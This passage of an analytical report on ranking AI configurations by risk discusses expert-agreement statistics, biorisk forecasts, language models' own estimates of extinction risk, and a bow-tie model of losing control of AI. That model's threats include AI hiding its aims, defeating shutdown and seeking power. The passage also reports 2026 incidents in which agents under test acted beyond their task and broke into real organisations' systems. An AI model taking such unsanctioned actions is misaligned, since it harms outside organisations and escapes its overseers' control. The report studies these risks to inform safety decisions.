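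D may therefore share some blind spots with the other base model, yet differ enough that the uncertainty does not cancel. The company should also check where D's training data came from. Kim and colleagues found two models from different developers that gave the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time, although they knew of no public statement that the two were related. If D's training data includes text generated by the other base model, D may be less separate than its description suggests.

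Some of the steadying effect does not depend on the base model. The number of malicious users and the strength of laboratory security are the same for B and D if both assistants attract the same people, so the analyst can still draw those inputs once for both. The company can also have one team test both models with the same tasks and amount of time. A team that is generally too optimistic will then be too optimistic about both, though it may still be better at finding one model's faults than the other's.

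## Whether experts who disagree on the numbers agree on the order

A team that is too optimistic about every model can still rank two models correctly, and the same may be true of the experts who supply a risk model's inputs. If they disagree about how dangerous the assistant is but agree that B is safer than C, the company could act on that ranking. It would first need to know whether experts do agree on the order, and whether they agree because they know something or because they have read the same papers.

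### Measuring agreement on order

Suppose three experts estimate the yearly risk from three of the configurations:

| | A | C | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 0.01 | 0.006 | 0.002 |
| Second expert | 0.001 | 0.0008 | 0.0001 |
| Third expert | 0.0001 | 0.00007 | 0.00003 |

The first and third experts' estimates for A differ by a factor of 100, yet all three experts rank A as the most dangerous and B as the safest. Experts can also nearly agree on the numbers but disagree on the order. If one puts B at 0.00040 and C at 0.00041, and another reverses the two figures, they would choose different configurations.

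For two experts, the usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation, which uses only the rank that each expert gives to each option:

$$r_s = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of options and $d$ is the difference between an option's two ranks. The result is 1 if the orders are the same and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

For more than two experts, analysts use Kendall's $W$. They add up the ranks each option received from all $m$ experts, and let $S$ be the sum of the squared differences between these totals and their average. Then

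$$W = \frac{12S}{m^2(n^3-n)}$$

$W$ is 1 when every expert gives the same order and 0 when the totals are all equal. In the table the totals are 3, 6 and 9, so $S$ is 18 and $W$ is 1.

If the third expert swapped B and C, the totals would be 3, 7 and 8, and $W$ would still be high, at 0.78, even though the experts would be split two to one on B and C, the only options that matter to a company that has already ruled out A. With so few options, experts can also agree by luck. Three people who ranked three options at random would all give the same order 1 time in 36.

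Published studies often give only a group's median for each option, which can hide the order that most individuals prefer. Here are three more invented estimates, in chances per 100,000:

| | B | C |
|---|---|---|
| First expert | 1 | 2 |
| Second expert | 5 | 3 |
| Third expert | 6 | 7 |
| Median | 5 | 3 |

The medians rank C as safer, although two of the three experts think B is.

### Forecasts of an epidemic, with and without safeguards

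Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity how AI might change the risk of an epidemic. They put the same questions to 22 superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments. Participants estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then estimated it again on the assumption that AI had reached certain abilities, and that companies and governments had adopted certain safeguards. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* gives the experts' medians:

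| Assumption | Median yearly risk |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists at solving problems with experiments | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The last row combines two kinds of safeguard. AI companies stop users from getting round their models' restrictions, and the law requires sellers of synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders. Together these remove about 90% of the increase. The figure doesn't show how much the AI companies' safeguards would achieve alone, which a company adding a filter would want to know.

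These medians do not show that individual participants ordered the scenarios alike. Probably few put the third row below the fourth, since few people expect safeguards to make an epidemic more likely, but that comparison is as easy as A against C. The first and last rows are harder to compare, because 0.3% and 0.4% are close enough that individuals could disagree about which scenario is riskier.

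Individual estimates can differ greatly. Parry, Williams and colleagues later asked 77 forecasters a similar question in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median was again 0.3%, but a quarter of the forecasters answered 0.005% or less and another quarter 1% or more, so the middle half of the answers spanned a factor of 200. Superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists still agreed on the direction of change, with each group giving higher estimates when told to assume that AI helped novices more in the laboratory.

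An earlier forecasting tournament, held in 2022, shows agreement on order alongside a hundredfold gap in size. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* gives these medians:

| | Superforecasters | Biorisk experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from an engineered pathogen | 0.8% | 3% |
| Extinction from an engineered pathogen | 0.01% | 1% |
| Extinction from a natural pathogen | 0.0018% | 0.01% |

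Superforecasters and biorisk experts put the three risks in the same order. Part of that order follows from logic, because anything that causes extinction is also a catastrophe, so only the comparison between engineered and natural pathogens required judgement. Superforecasters thought extinction from an engineered pathogen was about six times as likely as from a natural one, while the biorisk experts thought it was a hundred times as likely. The experts' estimates were therefore not all higher by the same factor, so the disagreement does not cancel when the risks are compared.

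### A shared prediction that failed

The forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues also predicted the outcome of an experiment. Active Site, a non-profit organisation, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. It assigned them at random either to use the internet alone or to use the internet and several language models from the summer of 2025. The figures below are the shares who completed all three core tasks:

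| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median prediction | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists' median prediction | 30% | 40% |
| Median prediction of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists' predictions were far higher than the superforecasters', but both groups expected novices with AI to do better than novices without it. The novices with AI did slightly worse, though the difference was not statistically significant.

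The forecasters may still have had the order right, because the percentages amount to roughly five successes against four, too few to rule out a modest benefit from AI. But they are evidence against the benefit the forecasters expected, since a 27% success rate would have meant about 20 successes in the AI group. The result also applies only to models from mid-2025 and is weak evidence about later ones.

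Participants in the 2025 study also largely agreed on another forecast that proved wrong. Most expected AI to match the top virologists on the problem-solving test only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model could already do so by April 2025. Here they underestimated AI, whereas in the laboratory trial they overestimated it.

Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, having seen the trial's results and each other's forecasts. Thirty left their estimate of the risk of an outbreak unchanged, 26 lowered it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the range of answers narrowed considerably. Parry and colleagues attribute the greater consensus to both the results and the other forecasts. The survey could not separate their effects, although only the results were new evidence about the world.

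### What SaferAI's two checks can prove

Murray and colleagues planted three false figures among twelve, and a cybersecurity expert objected to all three. An expert who notices only half of such errors would still catch all three 1 time in 8. The result also means less if he objected to many sound figures too, since a reviewer who picked six of the twelve at random would include all three false ones 1 time in 11. And he could only notice errors that conflicted with what he already believed, so a figure based on a mistaken assumption he shared with the modellers would have seemed right to him.

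In the other check, the simulated experts closely matched one of two human groups. This is weak evidence of accuracy, because nobody knows which group was closer to the truth and the language model had two chances of a match.

This result is even weaker evidence that experts agree on order. The questions described attackers whose AI could solve harder and harder tasks, so almost anyone would give rising estimates. If one group answered 10%, 20% and 30% and another answered 30%, 35% and 60%, their rank correlation would be 1, but only because the questions suggested the order. A better test would ask experts to compare pairs whose order is not obvious, such as two filters that the company then tests on the same dangerous answers.

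### Asking language models about the risk of language models

Simulated experts are attractive because they are cheaper than human ones. SaferAI spent about $10,000 and eight weeks to obtain human estimates for a single scenario. There is also some evidence that simulated experts can forecast well. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) cites work in which language models came close to the accuracy of human crowds on forecasting questions whose outcomes are now known. Estimates of the risk of a catastrophe caused by A or B can't be checked against known outcomes.

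A large survey of language models shows how misleading their agreement could be. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models from 33 developers for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. He compared their answers with those of 1,321 AI researchers to the same question:

| | Language models | AI researchers |
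|---|---|---|
| Median | 10% | 5% |
| Range of the middle 90% | 3.5% to 15.8% | 0% to 70% |

The models' answers also showed some agreement on order. For 221 of the 241 models, most answers put loss of control over AI as the most likely of four possible causes. This would be overwhelming evidence if it came from 241 independent experts.

Kauk thinks the answers probably reflect the models' training data, which includes published surveys of experts, and choices developers made in training, so he does not regard them as independent judgements. The models referred to surveys, experts or forecasters in 18% of the explanations. If the models' errors had an average correlation of 0.5, all 241 would be worth about two independent estimators under the formula for panels in the previous section.

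Using such a model as an expert is therefore circular. If it learned its answer from published surveys, it will agree with the experts whether or not they are right, and a company that counts its answer as another opinion counts the same surveys twice.

The other problem is specific to ranking. Suppose C's filters miss the same dangers as the base model, and the company uses that model to estimate how often the filters will fail. The estimate will leave out those dangers, so the fault that makes C dangerous also lowers its estimated risk. Using an estimator with a different base model would reduce this problem, though it may have been trained on the same surveys.

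Kauk leaves open whether models have some real knowledge of their own abilities. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, as one might expect if models had such knowledge. But newer models agreed more closely with each other, which could mean that they had more training data in common. He suggests testing whether the estimates stay the same when developers leave published estimates out of the training data, and whether the estimates follow measured capabilities.

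### Where 272 experts still differ

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts to rate 24 kinds of AI risk over the next five years. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see each other's ratings and reasons in between. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, for example more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, if no new measures are taken against AI risk. With practical measures, only five stayed above 10%.

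The top of the ranking depends on the measure. "Dangerous capabilities" and "competitive dynamics" (developers racing each other to release systems) tied for first place in average severity, at 3.49 out of 5. Dangerous capabilities ranked higher by average estimated chance of catastrophe, at 21.5% (95% confidence interval 16.9% to 26.4%) against 16.6% (12.0% to 21.6%). The overlap between these intervals does not settle whether the experts rank one risk above the other, because the same panel rated both. Counting how many experts rated each risk higher would be more informative.

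The order also changes with the measures taken. Environmental harm was among the five risks that stayed above 10%, though it had not been among the five most severe without the measures. Competitive dynamics was not among the five that stayed above 10%. So the experts expected the measures to work better against some risks than others. Similarly, if an AI company ranks base models by danger and then adds safeguards, the order may change because the safeguards may work better on one model than another.

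Experts remained uncertain after three rounds, often giving substantial probability to both moderate harm and catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues interpret this as doubt about how bad the harm will be rather than whether it will happen. In other cases, the experts were unsure what the question meant. The severity scale had no category for harm to AI systems themselves, and several experts said their ratings of that risk reflected confusion about the framing.

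The categories can also affect the order. Saeri and colleagues treat dangerous capabilities as a separate category from weapons and cyberattacks, but an AI that helps someone make a biological weapon could belong to either. Moving such cases from one category to the other could change which ranks higher, even if no one changed their mind about the danger. Saeri and colleagues add that their figures summarise beliefs rather than measured frequencies, and that small changes to the severity scale could move a risk across the 10% line.

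### Weighting experts by their record

An analyst can test experts with questions whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. In the method Roger Cooke published in 1991, experts give ranges for these questions as well as for the ones under study. Experts get more weight in the final estimate if their ranges contain the true values about as often as they claimed and are narrow enough to be informative. *Scalable Delphi* counts this performance weighting among the standard tools for high-stakes decisions.

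Suppose an expert gives 90% ranges for ten such questions. About one range should miss the true value. If five or more miss, the expert is almost certainly overconfident, because a well-calibrated expert would miss that many only about 1 time in 600.

Overconfidence makes a ranking look more reliable than it is, even when the best guesses are right. In the earlier table for A and B, with a ratio of five and a correlation of 0.5, widening the 90% intervals from a factor of 100 to a factor of 1,000 leaves the order unchanged but raises the chance of choosing the wrong configuration from 13% to 22%.

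Parry and colleagues ran a test similar to Cooke's. They scored their forecasters on 12 questions with known outcomes, using a rule that gives higher scores to ranges that are both accurate and informative, and selected the top fifth. This group contained ten superforecasters, five biosecurity experts and no virologists. Before they knew the trial's results, their median estimate for an outbreak was 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for all the forecasters.

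However, the middle half of this group's answers still ran from 0.01% to 0.725%, a factor of more than 70. Selecting the best forecasters narrowed the disagreement, but most of it remained. Success at predicting a laboratory trial may also be weak evidence of good judgement about epidemics, and the cut-off of one fifth was arbitrary, as Parry and colleagues acknowledge.

The company could use Cooke's approach to test experts on order as well as size. It could ask them which of two filters will miss more dangerous answers, or whether B's users will run more code by hand than A's, and then measure both. An expert who does well on such questions deserves some trust in ranking B and C, but less on unauthorised actions, for which there are no outcomes to learn from.

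### Knowledge or common reading

Experts on AI risk form a small community. Four of the eleven people who wrote the workshop report by Jackson and colleagues also co-wrote the Delphi study, and many of that study's authors served on its panel. One of the four, Malcolm Murray, led SaferAI's methodology paper. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* acknowledges four of the 2025 forecasting study's thirteen authors. Such overlap is normal in a new field and does not make anyone's estimates wrong, but it means that a forecast, a workshop and a risk model that support the same order may not be independent evidence.

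So far, experts agree mainly that more capable AI raises the risk and safeguards lower it, as their shared assumptions would lead them to expect. They may well be right, but when the laboratory trial tested one of these claims, the expected benefit did not appear. None of these studies asked experts to choose between two configurations of the same product. The experts' agreement is therefore weak support for ranking B above C, or either above D.

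A company can learn more from its own experts by asking each of them to rank the configurations and give reasons before any discussion. The discussion stage of the IDEA protocol can lead experts to adopt each other's views, so the analyst should calculate $W$ before and after it. Suppose ten experts all rank B as safer than C, and eight of them cite the same paper on filters that fail together. The company then has at most three separate grounds for the ranking, and it should check whether that paper's findings apply to its own filters.

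## Whether missing pathways and independence assumptions change the order

Experts who prefer configuration B to C are usually judging the pathways shown in a diagram. If the diagram omits a pathway or shows linked failures as independent, every expert who uses it can make the same mistake. Anyone can see how much such choices matter in one published model by recalculating its results, because its full table of inputs is public.

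### A bow-tie model of losing control of AI

*Monte Carlo Probabilistic Assessment of Loss of Human Control Over Advanced AI* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, estimates the chance that humans lose control of advanced AI by 2070. Its model is a bow-tie, a diagram with the top event in the middle, a fault tree of causes on the left and an event tree of consequences on the right.

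The left side has six threats. They include an AI that repeatedly improves itself, an AI that hides its aims until it can act on them, and people who use AI as a weapon. Two or three barriers stand against each threat. The total is

$$P(\text{loss of control}) = \sum_{i=1}^{6} t_i \prod_j b_{ij}$$

where $t_i$ is the probability of threat $i$ and $b_{ij}$ is the probability that barrier $j$ against it fails. Self-improvement, for example, has a probability of 0.15, and its three barriers fail with probabilities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.45, so it contributes about 1.6%.

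Each input has a triangular distribution defined by its lowest, most likely and highest values. The modellers drew 1,000 sets of inputs, sampling each input independently. The median result was 12.8%, with a 90% interval from 11.3% to 14.4%.

The evidence behind the inputs is thin. The model assumes that containment (keeping an AI in a sealed environment) fails 50% to 70% of the time. This range comes partly from role-playing games in which one person played an AI and tried to persuade another to release it. For many other barriers, the modellers inferred a range because no source stated one. They also based several threat probabilities on published estimates of the overall risk from AI, so their result's agreement with those estimates is little evidence that it is correct.

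The preprint also reports an expected severity of 1.85 on a ten-point scale if control is lost, and concludes that the barriers on the right side limit the harm. But the 1.85 already includes the chance of losing control, which the formula multiplies by the severity. Without that multiplication, the inputs give about 14, which is above the top of the scale because the formula adds the scores of six consequences.

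In the same month, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, argued that nobody can yet quantify this risk step by step, because there is no agreed way to divide loss of control into steps, no past catastrophe from which to estimate a rate, and no mature test of how inclined a model is to misbehave.

### Why independent draws give a narrow interval

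The interval is very narrow for a question on which one survey cited in the preprint found answers from 10% to 80%. It is narrow largely because the inputs are drawn independently, although the preprint presents the narrowness as a sign of consistency. In a typical draw, some threats are more likely than expected and others less likely, so the errors partly cancel in the sum.

If $n$ pathways contribute equally, each with a relative standard deviation $c$, and every pair has a correlation $r$, the relative standard deviation of their sum is

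$$c\,\sqrt{\frac{1+(n-1)r}{n}}$$

With six pathways and $c = 20\%$, this gives 8% when the pathways are independent, 14% when $r$ is 0.4, and 20% when they are perfectly correlated.

The threats are probably correlated to some extent. Jackson and colleagues point out that an AI model's capabilities tend to rise together, so a model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at evading detection. Similarly, self-improvement, power-seeking and deception all become more likely if future AI is more capable than expected.

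The preprint's sensitivity analysis shows how much this could matter. When the modellers set all six threat probabilities to their lowest values, the total fell to about 8.2%, and when they set them all to their highest values, it rose to about 17.9%. Both figures are well outside the published interval.

Those are extremes, so comparing 90% intervals is fairer. The calculations from here on use the preprint's inputs but are not in the preprint and have had no outside review. If the threats are perfectly correlated and the barriers stay independent, the 90% interval runs from roughly 9.5% to 16.5%, more than twice the published width. The total is about 4% if every input, including the barriers, is at its lowest value, and about 30% if every input is at its highest.

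Correlation between threats widens the interval but does not change the average, so it affects only how certain the ranking is. For example, an alternative with unrelated inputs and an estimated risk of 16% would look clearly worse than 12.8% given the published interval, but not given the wider one. Options that share their inputs, as A and B do, are less affected.

### How the order of the threats depends on independence

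The assumption that barriers against the same threat fail independently has a larger effect, because it lowers the average itself. The table compares this published assumption with the opposite extreme, in which a threat's barriers fail together as often as their failure rates allow.

| Threat | Barriers | Contribution if barriers fail independently | Contribution if they fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
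| AI hides its aims | 3 | 2.9% | 9.8% |
| Malicious misuse | 2 | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| AI defeats shutdown | 3 | 2.3% | 5.9% |
| AI seeks power | 3 | 2.0% | 7.3% |
| AI improves itself | 3 | 1.6% | 6.0% |
| AI's values become fixed | 3 | 1.6% | 5.7% |
| **Total** | | **12.9%** | **39.2%** |

Malicious misuse drops from second place to last. It has only two barriers, so multiplying their failure probabilities lowers its estimated risk the least, and correcting for dependence between barriers raises it the least. It is still last if the true values lie halfway between the two columns. A government that used the published order to decide which threat to work on would be assuming that barriers fail independently, which common-cause failure could easily make false.

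Carlucci and colleagues modelled a coding agent (an AI that writes and changes software on its own) inside a typical AI company, and found that ordinary variation in daily work could gradually make safeguards less independent of each other. For instance, if human reviewers begin to skim whatever the automatic monitor has passed, their review adds little protection beyond the monitor.

### Why alignment techniques ranked first

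The preprint also ranks four groups of barriers by how much the total changes when a group moves to its strongest or weakest values. Alignment techniques, which are meant to keep an AI pursuing the goals people give it, change the total by about 10.5% of its value. International governance and shutdown mechanisms change it by 5% to 6%, and access control by about 4%.

This looks like a list of spending priorities, but the groups differ in how many threats the modellers set them against. The next table repeats the calculation for every kind of barrier on the left side of the diagram:

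| Barrier | Threats it acts on | Fall in the total at the barrier's strongest values |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on computing power and model size | 3 | 11.5% |
| Alignment techniques | 3 | 10.5% |
| Interpretability and monitoring | 2 | 7.0% |
| International governance | 2 | 6.3% |
| Shutdown mechanisms (two barriers) | 1 | 5.2% |
| Access control | 1 | 4.3% |
| Training the AI to accept correction | 1 | 3.8% |
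| Attacks by test teams, and audits | 1 | 3.1% |
| Oversight of the AI's values | 1 | 2.2% |
| Containment | 1 | 2.1% |

The order follows the number of threats exactly. Almost every barrier's failure probability can move by 15% to 25% of its middle value, so the barriers differ mainly in how much of the total risk passes through each. The preprint's comparison omits limits on computing power, although by its own inputs they rank above alignment techniques.

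A barrier that works against three threats is worth more than an equally good one that works against only one, so the ranking should reflect how many threats each barrier covers. But where to place each barrier was a judgement, and none of the 1,000 draws varied it. Access control in this model includes licences to build powerful AI, which might also keep a careless developer from building an AI that improves itself or hides its aims. If access control is added to those two threats with the same failure probability, it changes the total by 9.7%, compared with 7.9% for governance, 7.7% for alignment techniques and 6.5% for shutdown mechanisms. This moves access control from last of the four to first without changing any of the published numbers.

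### When an omitted pathway reverses a ranking

The same kind of judgement decides which pathways are in a model at all. Let $q_A$ and $q_B$ be the risks from everything the company's model omits. B is safer than A as long as

$$q_B - q_A < R_A - R_B$$

where $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the modelled risks. With the fault tree's figures, the right-hand side is 0.00016. A missing pathway that adds equally to both therefore leaves the order intact. One that only B has will reverse the order if its risk is above 0.00016 a year.

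Events in 2026 revealed a pathway that begins when AI companies and government institutes test how well agents can hack. Some of those agents acted on real systems outside the test. *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI agents in permissive tests that involved real external systems. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that agents in the UK AI Security Institute's tests attacked "real people and organizations". In October, India's cybersecurity agency said that models under test had broken into Indian organisations' live systems and read confidential records (The Straits Times, *Rogue AI agents broke into Indian firms’ live systems, government says*, 2026). None of the organisations had noticed, and the agency learned of the breaches from the AI companies.

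These accounts describe intrusions, not catastrophes, so they show that the pathway's early steps occur but not how often those steps would lead to mass deaths. The UK tests were permissive by design, so they are a poor guide to ordinary use. The Indian case does not show that outside defences always fail, because if a good defence had stopped an agent, there would have been no breach to disclose.

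The pathway could change the company's ranking. Before release, the company tests its base model with tools and without safeguards, to find out everything it can do. A, B and C share that base model and therefore share the risk of testing it. D's tests may be much safer if D cannot write working attacks. Suppose D's risk in use is 0.0001 a year, and spread the risk from testing over the same year:

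| | Risk in use | Risk from testing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0002 | 0.0001 | 0.0003 |
| B | 0.00004 | 0.0001 | 0.00014 |
| C | 0.000165 | 0.0001 | 0.000265 |
| D | 0.0001 | 0 | 0.0001 |

Including the risk from testing does not change the order of A, B and C, but it moves D from second place to first. Any testing risk above 0.00006 would do the same. The change matters only if the company chooses before it tests. Once it has tested the base model, that risk is in the past, and B is again the best choice unless B needs more tests of the same kind.

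### Whether earlier models had included testing

The fault tree for A and B omits this pathway because its unauthorised action happens after release. Most published models have a similar gap.

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a fault tree for an AI that improves itself until it far exceeds human intelligence. Six conditions must all hold for a catastrophe, and one is "containment fails". An AI that broke out of a test would meet that condition. But they treated testing as a reason to confine an AI, not as a source of danger, and their tree concerns a superintelligence rather than agents like those of 2026. They gave no probabilities because they considered many of the quantities too uncertain.

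The bow-tie likewise treats testing only as protection, with attacks by test teams as a barrier against power-seeking. Containment came last in the table because it is a barrier against self-improvement alone. It would have ranked much higher if the modellers had put it between the AI and every threat except human misuse.

SaferAI's method builds each scenario from an attacker, a target and a type of attack. That suits misuse, but an agent that exceeds its task during a test involves no human attacker, so an analyst would not find this pathway by listing attackers.

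In April, shortly before most of the known incidents, Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) warned in the guide *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that companies use their most capable models internally for weeks or months before release, partly for safety testing. OpenAI used GPT-4 this way for about six months, and Anthropic had its Mythos Preview model for at least six weeks before announcing it. A yearly risk estimate that starts at release leaves out this period. Delaney and colleagues also listed harmful actions that a model takes on its own initiative as one of two main threats. This came close to describing the known incidents, but the harms they emphasised were sabotage of the company's research, misuse by its staff and theft of the model, rather than an agent breaking into a stranger's computers.

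Carlucci and colleagues also limited their analysis to the company's internal use of coding agents. They found weaknesses that would matter in a test too. For example, the published safety frameworks they studied gave someone the authority to widen an AI's deployment but named nobody who could narrow it. They add that other analysts using the same methods might have found different hazards.

So the pathway was partly foreseen, but none of these works had estimated its probability.

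### Adding a leak for what the model omits

The simplest way to account for missing pathways is the leak, but the earlier example used the same leak for A and B, and a shared leak can never change their order. For a ranking, the analyst has to estimate a separate leak for each configuration and explain why the leaks differ. D's leak might be larger than B's if the company has studied D less, or smaller if D is less capable.

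Incident records can give a rough estimate of the leak, which is the risk from pathways missing from the model. If 5 of 20 recorded incidents fit no branch of the model, the modelled pathways account for the other 15, so the leak should be about a third of the modelled risk. This assumes that the model misses the same proportion of catastrophes as of minor incidents, which nobody can check.

The records also lag behind events. According to Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI* (2026), OpenAI's list had reached 19 incidents by October (a separate count from the UK's 19 actions). Most happened in May or June, but OpenAI identified or published them months later. An analyst who counted incidents in June, when the bow-tie preprint appeared, would have set the leak too low.

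It is more useful to report how large a difference between leaks would reverse the order. For A and B, that difference is 0.00016 a year, four times B's total modelled risk. For B and D, in the table above, it is 0.00006 a year. The order of A and B therefore holds under a larger difference in leaks than the order of B and D, although nobody knows the true leaks.

### Sensitivity analysis and stable rankings

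Sensitivity analysis can show which inputs affect a ranking. Jackson and colleagues note that errors in an input matter less if large changes to it barely affect the result. The analyst should vary inputs in groups as well as one at a time, since varying one threat at a time would have hidden the range from 8.2% to 17.9%. The analyst should also change the diagram, for instance by moving a barrier to another threat, but sensitivity analysis can't vary a pathway that is missing from the diagram.

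Jackson and colleagues warn that the extra quantities needed to model every correlation may be so uncertain that including them defeats the purpose. They see this as a reason to keep models small.

They also suggest testing whether the inputs keep the same order of importance when different experts estimate them. An input's importance can be measured by its Shapley value, which is its average effect on the result over every order in which the inputs could change. Suppose improving the filter alone cuts a risk by 4 units, improving the monitoring alone cuts it by 2, and improving both cuts it by 5. Improving the filter cuts the risk by 4 units if done first and by 3 if done second, so the filter's Shapley value is 3.5, and the monitoring's is 1.5. If most experts' estimates put the filter ahead, the order is stable.

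Jackson and colleagues say that a stable order shows internal coherence but does not guarantee that a model matches reality. In the bow-tie, the four groups of barriers rank in the same order whether all the threat probabilities are at their lowest or their highest values, but access control moves to first place when it is added to two more threats. An order can be stable because every set of inputs went into the same diagram.

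### Several models built separately

Using several diagrams partly addresses the problem of missing pathways, provided the teams draw them separately. If every team starts from the same published list of threats, their models will agree and will all omit what the list omits. Jackson and colleagues raise the possibility of standard components that different groups could reuse. These would make models easier to compare, but a pathway missing from a component would be missing from every model that used it.

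The order can also depend on how the company combines the teams' models. Suppose five teams compare B with D, and only one includes the testing pathway, at 0.0001 a year, while the other four overlook it. Averaging the results treats those four teams as if they had judged the pathway's risk to be zero, so B's risk rises by only 0.00002, to 0.00006, and B still ranks above D. If the teams first pool their lists of pathways and then estimate each one, B's risk is 0.00014 and D ranks first.

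Weather forecasters have a better way to average models, giving more weight to those that have predicted well. Jackson and colleagues cite this method as a precedent, but models of AI catastrophe have no record of prediction on which to base the weights.

Participants in their workshop generally agreed that a risk model should be updated when new evidence appears, not only on a fixed schedule. An agent's escape from a test is clearly such evidence. But if the company that ran the test takes months to notice or disclose the escape, every ranking made in the meantime will use the old diagram.

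## How well risk rankings have held up in chemical plants and spaceflight

Nobody can check a ranking of AI configurations against a record of catastrophes. Chemical plants and spacecraft have longer histories, so researchers can partly check risk rankings in those fields by looking at whether separate teams put the same hazards in the same order and whether later events supported a ranking.

### Seven teams at one ammonia plant

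Between 1998 and 2001, seven European teams analysed the risks of the same ammonia store in a project called ASSURANCE. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) compares the teams' results. The store could hold 15,000 tonnes of ammonia in a refrigerated tank and 1,000 tonnes in ten pressurised tanks. The ammonia arrived by ship, truck and pipeline.

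Seven teams worked from the same documents and considered the same eleven possible accidents, such as a pipe breaking or a tank bursting. Six teams estimated how often each accident would happen, and the seventh counted the barriers that would have to fail before it could happen.

The first estimates differed widely. For one 10-inch pipe, the highest was 20,000 times the lowest. Much of the gap arose because the teams understood the question differently. Some assumed that 10 metres of the pipe could break, while others assumed 900 metres, and only some allowed for the hours when the pipe was not in use. When the teams recalculated with the same lengths and hours, the highest estimate for that pipe was about 6 times the lowest.

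The teams still used different databases of failure rates, or took different figures from the same database, and they disagreed about which causes of failure to include. For the arm that unloads trucks, the highest estimate was still 14,000 times the lowest. One team had split that accident into four causes but could find data for only one, and its guesses about the other three made up most of its total.

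### Agreement at the top and bottom of the order

Lauridsen and colleagues found "good consensus on the ranking" among the six teams that used probabilities. To show the extent of this agreement, the table ranks the recalculated figures for the eight accidents that all six estimated, from most frequent (1) to least frequent (8), with an equals sign for a tie. The last column gives the seventh team's count of barriers, where a higher number means a less likely accident.

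| Accident | Team 1 | Team 2 | Team 3 | Team 4 | Team 5 | Team 7 | Barriers (team 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship unloading arm breaks | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 4-inch pipe to users breaks | 2 | 2 | 4 | 3= | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| Truck unloading arm breaks | 5 | 7 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| 4-inch pipe from a pressurised tank breaks | 4 | 6 | 3 | 3= | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 20-inch pipe from the refrigerated tank breaks | 3 | 3= | 5 | 3= | 8 | 5= | 2 |
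| Pressurised tank bursts | 6 | 3= | 7 | 7 | 2 | 5= | 3 |
| 8-inch feed pipe breaks | 7 | 5 | 6 | 3= | 6 | 7 | 3 |
| Truck's own tank bursts | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 4 | 8 | 1–2 |

All six teams ranked the ship arm first, and five ranked the truck's tank last. They agreed much less on the ranks in between. These ranks and the calculations that follow are based on the project's published estimates but do not appear in its report.

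Kendall's $W$, the measure of agreement described earlier, is about 0.6 for the whole table. Without the ship arm and the truck's tank, it falls to about 0.2, close to the 0.17 that six teams would average if they ranked the remaining accidents at random. The teams therefore agreed on which accident was most frequent and largely on which was least frequent, but hardly at all on the order of the others.

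Before the recalculation, $W$ was about 0.7. Using the same pipe lengths brought the estimates closer together but slightly reduced the agreement on order, probably because most teams had first treated the feed pipe as about a kilometre long, so it broke more often in their models than the short pipes did. Once every pipe was 10 metres long, small differences in the failure data decided the order. Similarly, experts should find it easier to agree on how to rank two AI configurations that differ greatly than two that are nearly the same.

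Some of the agreement also came from shared sources. Teams 1 and 2 both assumed 8 unloadings a year and a failure rate of 6 in 100,000 per unloading, so their identical estimates for the ship arm, 0.00048 failures a year, count as one piece of evidence.

### The team that counted barriers

The seventh team almost reversed the order. It found four barriers against the ship-arm accident and so ranked it among the least likely, while the other six teams ranked it most likely. It found only one or two barriers against a burst truck tank, which most of the other teams ranked least likely. Lauridsen and colleagues explain that counting barriers ignores how strong they are.

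A company makes the same mistake if it ranks C as safer than B because C has two filters and B has one. When the fault tree includes the filters' shared blind spot, C's risk is about four times B's.

### How far the gas would travel

A full risk ranking also depends on the consequences of each accident. The teams calculated how far from the plant ammonia would remain concentrated enough to kill 1% of people exposed for half an hour. In calm weather, their estimates ranged from 65 metres to 10 kilometres for a burst ship's tank, and from 570 metres to 3.8 kilometres for a burst pressurised tank.

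Five teams calculated both distances. Three found that gas from the ship's tank would travel further. The other two found that gas from the pressurised tank would, one of them by a narrow margin. The main difficulty was that little was known about how liquid ammonia behaves when it spills on water. The teams assumed that between 8% and 60% of it would evaporate.

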